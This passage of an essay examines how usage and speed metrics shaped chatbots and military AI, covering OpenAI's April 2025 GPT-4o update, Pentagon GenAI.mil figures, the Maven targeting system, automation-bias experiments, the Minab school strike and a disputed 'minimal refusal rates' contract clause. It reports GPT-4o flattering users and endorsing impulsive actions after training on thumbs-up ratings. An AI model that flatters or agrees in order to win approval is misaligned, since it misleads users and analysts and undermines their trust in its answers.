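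This is an example of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them to manage the economy. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This can happen without anyone cheating, since everyone on the team in the chatbot example could sincerely want version B.

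### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI made roughly this mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It also validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Training was part of the cause. OpenAI has a model write responses, rates them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

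The update then scored generally well on stored examples, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that users preferred the responses of this version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. User approval had therefore influenced both how OpenAI trained the model and how it chose between versions, so a test based on approval was unlikely to catch a fault that came partly from that training.

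Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. In either case, the testers had only their impressions to weigh against the favorable numbers. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published principles discouraged it and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

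OpenAI released the update anyway, because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It finished the release on Friday, April 25, and users soon complained. One asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got a response saying that the idea had potential. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. But the restored version was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

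OpenAI said the release was "the wrong call" and promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also started adding sycophancy tests and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. These sensible changes partly restore the weight that testers' judgment had lost.

They did not end the company's interest in usage. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Rising usage is hard to interpret as good news, because when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most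 had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since people who were already lonely or unwell may have used it more.

Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, said that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that this was controversial. Researchers used to judging their work by whether it impressed people asked why it mattered if anyone used it. OpenAI also hired thousands of people, many from large technology companies that compete for users' attention. This history supports the view that OpenAI picked up the habit of optimizing metrics during the rush to sell chatbots. It has already kept that habit after one embarrassing failure.

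### What the Pentagon counts on GenAI.mil

Joshua Marcuse of Google wrote in an essay for CNAS that the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil 54 days after the order to build it. By August 2026 the portal had 1.7 million active users, who had created 100,000 custom agents and processed about 11 million documents. Marcuse thinks the largest American companies would envy these numbers. The Pentagon gave the same user count at the end of August, according to Fortune (2026).

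Some of the usage claims are weaker than they look. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Emil Michael as saying in June that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day", up from 80,000 AI users in December. A few weeks earlier, CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported an official count of 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in more than five months, or roughly two a week. At just one prompt a day each, 1.5 million people would send 57 million in 38 days.

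Michael was probably counting everyone who had ever tried the portal. Eleven days after the speech, CDAO (2026) said that over 1.6 million staff "have used" GenAI.mil, without mentioning daily use. Graham later reported, in September, more than 2 million users in one week, a more informative figure because it covers a fixed period. That same week Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported a smaller group of heavy users, so people evidently find the portal worth returning to.

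None of this shows how often the answers are right. In February, the War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* cited "100% uptime since launch" as evidence of "proven reliability". Uptime is the share of time a system is available, so a chatbot that invents references can still have 100% uptime. The announcement also credited the portal with speeding up operations and improving its users' decisions, but gave no figure for either.

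The evidence about quality is mostly anecdotal. Michael described a report to Congress that took five hours of staff time instead of 200. In June, Fortune (2026) repeated a story from Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, whose short-staffed team had used the portal to write a congressional report and called it the best "we've written in the past five years". The team was judging its own work, and Glassman did not name the report. Michael also said that the Pentagon makes case studies of how people use the portal and shares them across the department. This is a good way to teach people new uses, but the case studies probably favor the uses that went well.

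As of June, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessment of the portal's output, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Nobody seems to have published any since. The article adds that the risk is fairly low for drafts of job descriptions and reports, because a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic. That is reasonable for a single draft, but the risk depends on how carefully people review, which the usage figures don't measure either.

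A basic check would not be expensive. The Pentagon could draw 400 finished documents at random and have specialists look for serious factual errors. The share of faulty documents in the sample would usually be within five percentage points of the share among all the documents, however many there were. The specialists could also record how long corrections took, to see how much of a saving like Michael's 195 hours remained.

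Any office that buys software for 3 million people wants to know whether they use it, because an unused license is a waste. This emphasis on usage therefore need not come from the labs, even though their product teams watch the same numbers. The Pentagon has also hired technology executives. Michael used to be a senior executive at Uber, and Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, came from the private sector, as did some of the team, according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The article also reports Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order for "AI deployment velocity metrics". If this way of judging software did come from consumer companies, the Pentagon could have brought it in through its own hiring, without the labs.

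### The Maven Smart System

Speed matters far more in the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the military uses to find and strike targets. It grew out of Project Maven, the program Google left in 2018. Palantir took over as the main industry partner, but many other companies contributed. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Probasco (2024) counted at least 21, including Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and several small AI firms. The defense contractor ECS Federal recruited and managed them.

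The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, developed the system with these companies through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers practiced finding, choosing and striking targets, first in simulations and eventually with live rounds. Engineers worked beside them and revised the software in 90-day cycles. The first experiment, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), but by 2022 the system was central to how the corps chose targets. By September 2026 every US combatant command was using it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026).

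*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how a strike can proceed. The system collects data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. A user selects a target and compares distance, time and fuel for the aircraft or weapons that could reach it. The user can then order the strike and watch the result, all on one screen. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

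Before Maven, people did much of this work by moving information between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Software that cuts the time spent gathering data could give people more time to think about each target. Whether it does depends on how many more targets their commanders then expect them to handle.

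### Seventy-two seconds

Army leaders wanted speed from the start. Probasco reports that General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the 18th Airborne Corps, judged its progress by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones. Probasco regards this as good management, with some reason, because it let the developers drop features that didn't help soldiers. Judging progress this way also made it easy to boast about speed and staffing.

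Two numbers from Probasco's study have become famous. The corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had the support of more than 2,000 people, and experts widely consider it the most efficient in American history. Army leaders also hoped the system would let units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, each choosing or dismissing a target.

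If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each person would make 50, or one every 72 seconds, assuming that one person handled each decision and nobody had anything else to do. If two people had to consider every target, each would have 36 seconds per target. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 would have 3.6 seconds for each. At the same overall pace, 2,000 people would have two hours for each decision.

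Nobody has reported that a 20-person cell reached this pace. Probasco gives the staffing comparison as a result and the 1,000 decisions as a hope, so combining them shows the pace soldiers would need to reach, not their current pace. The decisions also include dismissing targets, and a person can dismiss an obvious false alarm, such as a farm tractor, in a few seconds, leaving more time for harder cases.

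Even 72 seconds might not be much worse than the old arrangement. If Cukor's 3% is literally correct, an analyst with two hours for a target would have spent only about three and a half minutes analyzing it. The larger danger is that 72 seconds is an average. On a busy day the hard cases may all come at once, and a commander who has promised 1,000 decisions an hour may be reluctant to let one take twenty minutes.

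The journalist Katrina Manson found that an artillery targeter who had been skeptical of Maven came to trust it and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as targets appeared, with little idea why the system had flagged them, GZERO Media (2026) reported. This could be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or the targets could have been easy ones. The count of completed decisions would be the same in either case.

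### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system. That is hard to reconcile with The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), which puts the first day at nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq. If so, the military had already struck more than 500 targets in a comparable attack without Maven. The tenfold figure may instead refer to targets that planners find and strike at short notice, or to what a staff of a given size can do.

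A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. This is about 4% of the rate that Army leaders had hoped for, and the military had far more than 20 people working on it. But each strike can involve several decisions, and the total leaves out every target that people rejected. Manson reports that Maven could "process" about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them. These figures count targets processed, not attacks or deaths.

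It is also unclear how much the software contributed to choosing targets. Michael told his June audience that experts still draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps decide when to strike, given the weather and the position of friendly forces. CSIS describes users selecting targets that AI has detected. Both accounts could be true if planners had listed fixed sites such as air bases before the war and used Maven's detections mainly for moving targets. In that case, people may have studied many of the first day's targets for months, and the speed of the attack would be weak evidence of how carefully they chose those targets.

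A strike total also includes mistakes, so a hit on a school, like the one in the Iranian city of Minab, would add as much to it as a hit on a missile launcher. A faster system can make more mistakes even if it is more accurate. Suppose a slow process considers 100 possible targets a day and wrongly approves 2% of them, making two mistakes. A faster process that considers 1,000 a day and wrongly approves 0.5% makes five. The faster process prevents 15 mistakes if the military would eventually have considered the same 1,000 targets with the slow one, but adds three if the military considers the extra 900 only because it now can.

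The few public accuracy figures concern Maven's image recognition. According to the review *Point, click, destroy*, Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* describes models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but only 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The models also had trouble with snow in Ukraine. In another comparison, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. The current models are probably much better. CSIS writes that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" and that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, but it gives no error rate to support either statement.

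The military does test the system. MORSE Corporation, a company on ECS's team, tested it continuously during development, and Probasco found that soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed accuracy falling. This is encouraging because it means they were watching for errors and felt free to act on them. But in a memo of March 9, 2026, nine days into the Iran war, the Pentagon argued that making Maven a formal program would "enable rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). The Pentagon presumably thought the existing standards needed strengthening, and by then the military was already using the system to help choose and time strikes.

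### An older military habit

Militaries measured themselves by counting activity long before software companies existed. Air forces have reported tons of bombs dropped and sorties (single flights by one aircraft), though neither figure measures whether the bombs did any good. The US body count in Vietnam was an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target. The military measured progress partly by the number of enemy dead. Officers knew that their superiors wanted high numbers, and it was easy to count a dead civilian as a dead fighter.

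Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for much of that war, had analyzed statistics for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War. He took those methods to Ford, became its president, and brought them back to the Pentagon in 1961. Managing by numbers has therefore moved between the military and business for generations, which makes it hard to attribute to either one.

The military has also long wanted faster targeting. It already had a special cell for urgent targets in 2003, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a planning cycle for air attacks that has taken 72 hours for decades and that commanders would like to shorten. Slow planning did not prevent terrible errors, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Delay is also a problem when a missile launcher will have moved by the time somebody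 approves the strike. Stanley describes the aim at Maven as making "better decisions faster", and it would be unfair to assume that the Pentagon is insincere about wanting better decisions because it publishes more evidence of speed.

The dates also make it unlikely that the chatbot companies brought the emphasis on speed to Maven. Kurilla told staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. That was two years before ChatGPT and four years before Anthropic announced its partnership with Palantir. The Army had already chosen its goal when the labs supplied models that helped it go faster.

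The labs' own metrics could still affect military work through the models themselves, even if nobody uses consumer metrics in the military project. Google now releases some models to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, so a version chosen because consumers liked its answers can go straight to soldiers. A model that learned from thumbs-up ratings may be inclined to agree with an analyst who mistakes a blurry truck for a missile launcher. GZERO Media reported that the military knows models can be sycophantic but does not yet have a sufficient fix. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said whether it chooses versions of ChatGPT for the Pentagon separately, or whether its new sycophancy tests include military questions.

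## Frictionless design and human review

Removing a step from software usually makes it faster and more popular, so a company that judges its products by speed and usage will keep removing steps. Most of the steps removed from a shopping app were only a nuisance, but a step removed from software that recommends targets may have been where someone would have noticed a mistake.

### Removing effort and putting it back

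Designers of consumer products save users effort by setting defaults they know most people won't change and by combining several decisions in one button. Chatbot companies replace a page of search results with a short, confident summary, and they train their models to refuse fewer harmless requests. This works well when users can undo a mistake, for example by returning shoes or correcting an email.

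A targeting tool could have the same kind of design. Its screen would show a six-year-old satellite photograph with a box around a building, the label "weapons store" and a large button marked "approve". The photograph's date would appear only on another page. An analyst could agree in a second with one click, but disagreeing would take a minute because it would require opening a menu, choosing a category and typing a reason.

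Designers of cockpits and other safety-critical equipment deliberately keep some of the effort that a frictionless design would remove. The invented tool could show the photograph's date beside the building, along with the label's uncertainty. It could block approval of any photograph more than a year old until someone had looked for a newer one. A second analyst could examine the site without seeing the label or the first analyst's answer, which would make the two judgments independent.

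Extra steps and warnings can also do harm. People who see "Are you sure?" fifty times a day soon click "yes" without reading. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET study by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which so many alerts went off that the pilots had great difficulty understanding what was happening. The study also compares Airbus software, which stops pilots from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits, with Boeing's, which warns pilots but lets them override it. Both companies have good safety records, so consistent design and training may matter more than the exact amount of friction.

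Tesla, a consumer company, had a habit of making its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, easy to use. It changed that habit, at least partly, when the US road safety regulator pressed it to add friction to cars already on the road. The regulator had examined nearly 1,000 crashes involving Autopilot and concluded that the design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when a driver switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still ignore some of these measures, and the regulator opened a new investigation a few months later.

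### Fifty wrong recommendations

Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through. If a smoother interface leads them to approve faster and they catch only 50%, they let 25 through, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed.

If the company then improves the model until only 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, reviewers who catch half of them still let 10 through. The model makes 60% fewer errors, but the military misses as many as it did with the worse model and more careful reviewers.

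People may also check less carefully because the model has improved. In a 2016 review of experiments, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 400 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

A second reviewer who also catches 80% of errors would reduce the first reviewer's 10 missed errors to two, but only if they tend to miss different things. If both rely on the same outdated file, the second may catch none of the errors it causes.

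Careful review takes time, so it matters where designers direct the extra effort. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations rely on old data, and 30 of the 50 errors are among them. Spending ten extra minutes on each of those 100 would take about 17 hours of staff time, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. If reviewers then caught 90% of the errors in that group and still caught half of the others, they would miss 13 errors instead of 25. The system can direct reviewers to the right 100 only if it records the age of its data.

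Reviewers can also be too suspicious. If they wrongly reject 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, they lose 95 of them, and some of those might have identified missile launchers about to fire.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured how often future Army officers follow bad advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each picture and part of the aircraft obscured. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether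 the recommendation was right.

The study compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. This group had done the same task in 2022 as part of an experiment with 9,000 adults, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). In the five easier rounds, where careful people could work out the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of rounds and the comparison group did so in 9.0%.

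Those percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers estimated that when the AI's advice was wrong, cadets changed their answer to a wrong one 8.3% of the time and the public did so 18.2% of the time.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They treat this as algorithm aversion, an excessive distrust of machines. But the figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of all rounds. At that rate, they would have received advice in about 519 easier rounds, and the analysis includes 516. The researchers acknowledge that people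 may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust.

The researchers described some advisers, both human and AI, as extensively tested and others as still being tested. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the first group and 4.6% with the second, while the public hardly distinguished between them. The advisers described as tested were no more accurate, because the researchers had randomized the advice. This matters for design because, in real use, an undeserved label could mislead trained people who have learned to pay attention to it.

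This evidence about cadets is encouraging, but it applies only loosely to a targeting staff at war. The cadets were about 22, no one's life depended on their answers, and ten rounds are too few to make anybody bored or complacent. They also got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52%, close to guessing. The experiment couldn't show whether military training caused the difference. It also didn't test what happens when a system fails to raise an alarm and the user, expecting one, does nothing.

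### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis are air-defense systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to hit them. Both offer several levels of automation, and at the highest, the system fires by itself unless a person stops it. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, the two services took very different approaches to these similar systems.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. This was reasonable because a ballistic missile leaves its target very little time to respond. But critics said that training emphasized rote drills over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic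 mode and misidentified an aircraft. A person formally made the decision to attack, but confirming attacks had become part of the drill.

The Navy trained its crews to rely more on their own judgment. Several sailors take part in identifying a radar contact, even when Aegis could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for telling friend from foe may malfunction, but it was written after the Navy's worst Aegis accident, so it isn't evidence of what sailors learned before then.

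That accident happened in July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a military aircraft descending toward them. The display may have contributed to the mistake, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude and sailors had to read it from a smaller one.

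The Patriot crews trusted their system when it was wrong, whereas the *Vincennes* crew disregarded correct information from theirs. The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because there were so few accidents and they happened fifteen years apart, when the crews faced different threats. But it suggests that an organization's defaults and drills affect the kind of mistake its people make.

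Some accounts put less emphasis on the crews. A 2017 CNAS report attributes the Patriot shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both these accidents to flaws in how the military buys and develops software. It also examines the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but its own review described designers' tendency to add automation without considering its effect on experienced operators. In 2019 the Navy announced it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

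The Army made automatic engagement the default more than a decade before OpenAI's founding, so the military did not need consumer companies to teach it to approve a machine's recommendations with little thought.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Chatbot users notice refusals more than any other kind of friction. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritize drone strikes, which is sensible for the public but makes it useless to an air force planning a lawful attack. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (September 2026) revealed that the Pentagon had wanted more compliant models. A contract document from the outlet's lawsuit describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates".

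OpenAI said it had never agreed to this. It said the document was an earlier draft from the Pentagon, which removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The records leave some doubt about whether the disputed version was a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was marked "draft". Both sides signed a separate document on February 6, which indicates that OpenAI accepted a contract version with the same number as the disputed one. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the disputed version was the signed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and days after that said the version was not final. The lawyer promised to provide the correct one but gave no date.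 OpenAI's February 27 agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

A mix-up over drafts is quite possible in a release of several hundred pages. The Intercept is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, but that doesn't affect what the document contains. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, interpreted "minimal refusal" as probably meaning few or no safeguards on the model. She may be right, but the document doesn't specify which requests the model should stop refusing. For example, an analyst who can't get a summary of a report about explosives has a legitimate complaint, and fixing it need not weaken the model's other safeguards.

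Refusals of this kind are also a poor way to catch targeting mistakes. They depend on the subject of a request, so a model that refuses every question about airstrikes blocks correct targets along with wrong ones. A more useful reply would be that a photograph is too old to identify the building. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2026) warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and invent justifications for it. A contract that rewarded a low refusal rate and counted "I can't tell" as a refusal would encourage models to do this.

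The consumer product in this dispute had more friction than the military customer wanted, so the dispute doesn't fit the idea that labs brought frictionless design to a cautious Pentagon. xAI fits that idea better because it advertised from the start that Grok would answer questions other chatbots rejected.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

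The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Just Security describes video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the Iranian naval base next to the school on the same day, and fragments that experts thought were consistent with one. No other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. The school building had once belonged to the base, which American forces were attacking.

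The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. In May the head of US Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). President Trump said in July that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report, though he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. Most public information about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials talking to reporters.

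Their accounts agree most closely that the intelligence was old. The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, and public information also showed a school there. An analyst had noted the change in 2019, but in a tool not linked to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

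Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* also reported that, according to officials who spoke to CNN, senior commanders bypassed alerts in critical databases warning that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reported that the alerts appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If this is right, the software showed users the age of the data but let them proceed anyway.

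Those commanders may have seen the same alert on many targets, in which case it was little help in judging this one. But a building next to a naval base stays in place, unlike a mobile missile launcher, so somebody could have checked it weeks before the war.

AI's role is the least certain. The military used the Maven Smart System in the day's attacks. In September, Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's unreleased review. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) says the report listed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing factors, which is a much weaker claim than the article's own headline. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's sources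 blamed humans instead.

These accounts could all be true. Software can recommend a site because an old record lists it as part of a base, and a person using the same record can approve it. Semafor points out that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new images. More reviewers would have helped only if one of them had checked another source.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Central Command also used Anthropic's Claude, reportedly to identify targets, among other things. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the school strike, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. He has also said that a human makes the final decision. A vendor that can't find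 out whether its model contributed to a disaster can't correct the model afterward, whatever its habits with consumer products.

The military may have been slow to learn from the strike. Cohen reported that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike, and that Central Command had restricted access to what investigators learned from interviews. Sources said this information could have helped commanders still launching strikes against Iran avoid mistakes. A US official replied that the internal investigation replaced the usual review and took longer because the failures went back years.

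OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot update within days of the first complaints. A military can't reverse a war so easily, but it could stop using a source of targets until someone had checked it. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause and an independent audit after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would add friction across the whole organization and would not depend on a tired analyst noticing a date.

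### Whether the screen makes a difference

Interface design affects mistakes in other fields. In 2018 a confusing drop-down menu contributed to a false warning of a missile attack on Hawaii. In the West Point experiment, one sentence about testing nearly doubled how often cadets changed their answers. The layout of a targeting screen very likely affects mistakes too.

The public evidence doesn't show that it made a difference in Minab. Commanders who knowingly bypassed a warning might have bypassed a larger one. A screen that rejected the old record might have stopped them, or they might have ordered someone to switch off that check. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and that AI can speed up such errors when it merely copies how the military already works.

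Outcomes in the field are also hard to interpret. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early uses of military AI in Somalia for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. He found no evidence that the AI reduced civilian harm, and reports that harm rose after it was introduced. But commanders, rules and the number of strikes can change at the same time as the software, so a rise in casualties doesn't show what effect the software had, or how its screen affected the people using it.

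The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to go too far in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) when it argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use, since Tesla could change two million cars with a software update and the Navy could change its throttles. Software companies can add a missing date to a screen in an afternoon, but they are less likely to do it if nobody asks, and Lewis says that militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features". By November 2026 Palantir was promoting its attention to civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

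A/B testing, the consumer companies' own method, would be a good way to find out which features help, if the winning version were the one whose users caught more mistakes. The Pentagon could randomly give 100 analysts the current screen and another 100 a version that shows the age of the data and prompts them for a reason before approval. Each analyst would review 50 old cases, five of them wrong, giving each group 500 chances to catch an error. That is probably enough to reveal a difference of ten percentage points. Timing the analysts would show how much longer the extra care took.

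## The labs' safety routines under military contracts

Before they took military contracts, the AI labs also had routines meant to prevent harm. They wrote usage policies (rules on what customers may do with a model) and trained their models to refuse dangerous requests. Before releasing a model, they had testers try to provoke harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and they sometimes released models in stages. These routines test persistence better than fast updates do, because the Pentagon wanted speed but objected to many of the labs' restrictions. If a restriction survived in military work, someone at the lab probably had to defend it.

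A lab's published rules may not match its practice, since it can leave a rule on its website without enforcing it, or delete one while its staff keep turning down the same kind of work. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon are an unusually helpful source because they put some of the company's working arrangements into court records.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google joined Project Maven through ECS Federal in September 2017. Human analysts checked what its software found in drone footage. The press revealed Google's role in March 2018, and thousands of employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. In June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would let the contract lapse the following year.

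A week later Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, added that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, so the pledge was narrower than the one employees had asked for. But in October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some of the necessary security approvals.

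The pledge weakened considerably before Google removed it. In December 2022 the company accepted a share of the Pentagon's next big cloud contract. In April 2024 it fired 28 employees after sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government, a very different response from the one in 2018. On February 4, 2025 it deleted the list of work it would not do. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but rules out no particular use.

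Google was almost twenty years old when it made the pledge, so the pledge was not a founding routine. The 2018 protest might count as a later sensitive period, but the resulting rule lasted less than seven years. DeepMind's commitment was older, as its founders reportedly obtained a promise when they sold the lab in 2014 that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging Google to end its military contracts. Some staff apparently still held to the early rule after management had given it up, but Google still put Gemini on the Pentagon's portal.

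Google dropped its pledge with little resistance, five months before the July 2025 contract and almost a year before the Pentagon ordered its officials to demand "any lawful use" in AI contracts. The company may have expected that demand, or it may have noticed that its rivals were already taking military work.

### OpenAI's ban and the controls that replaced it

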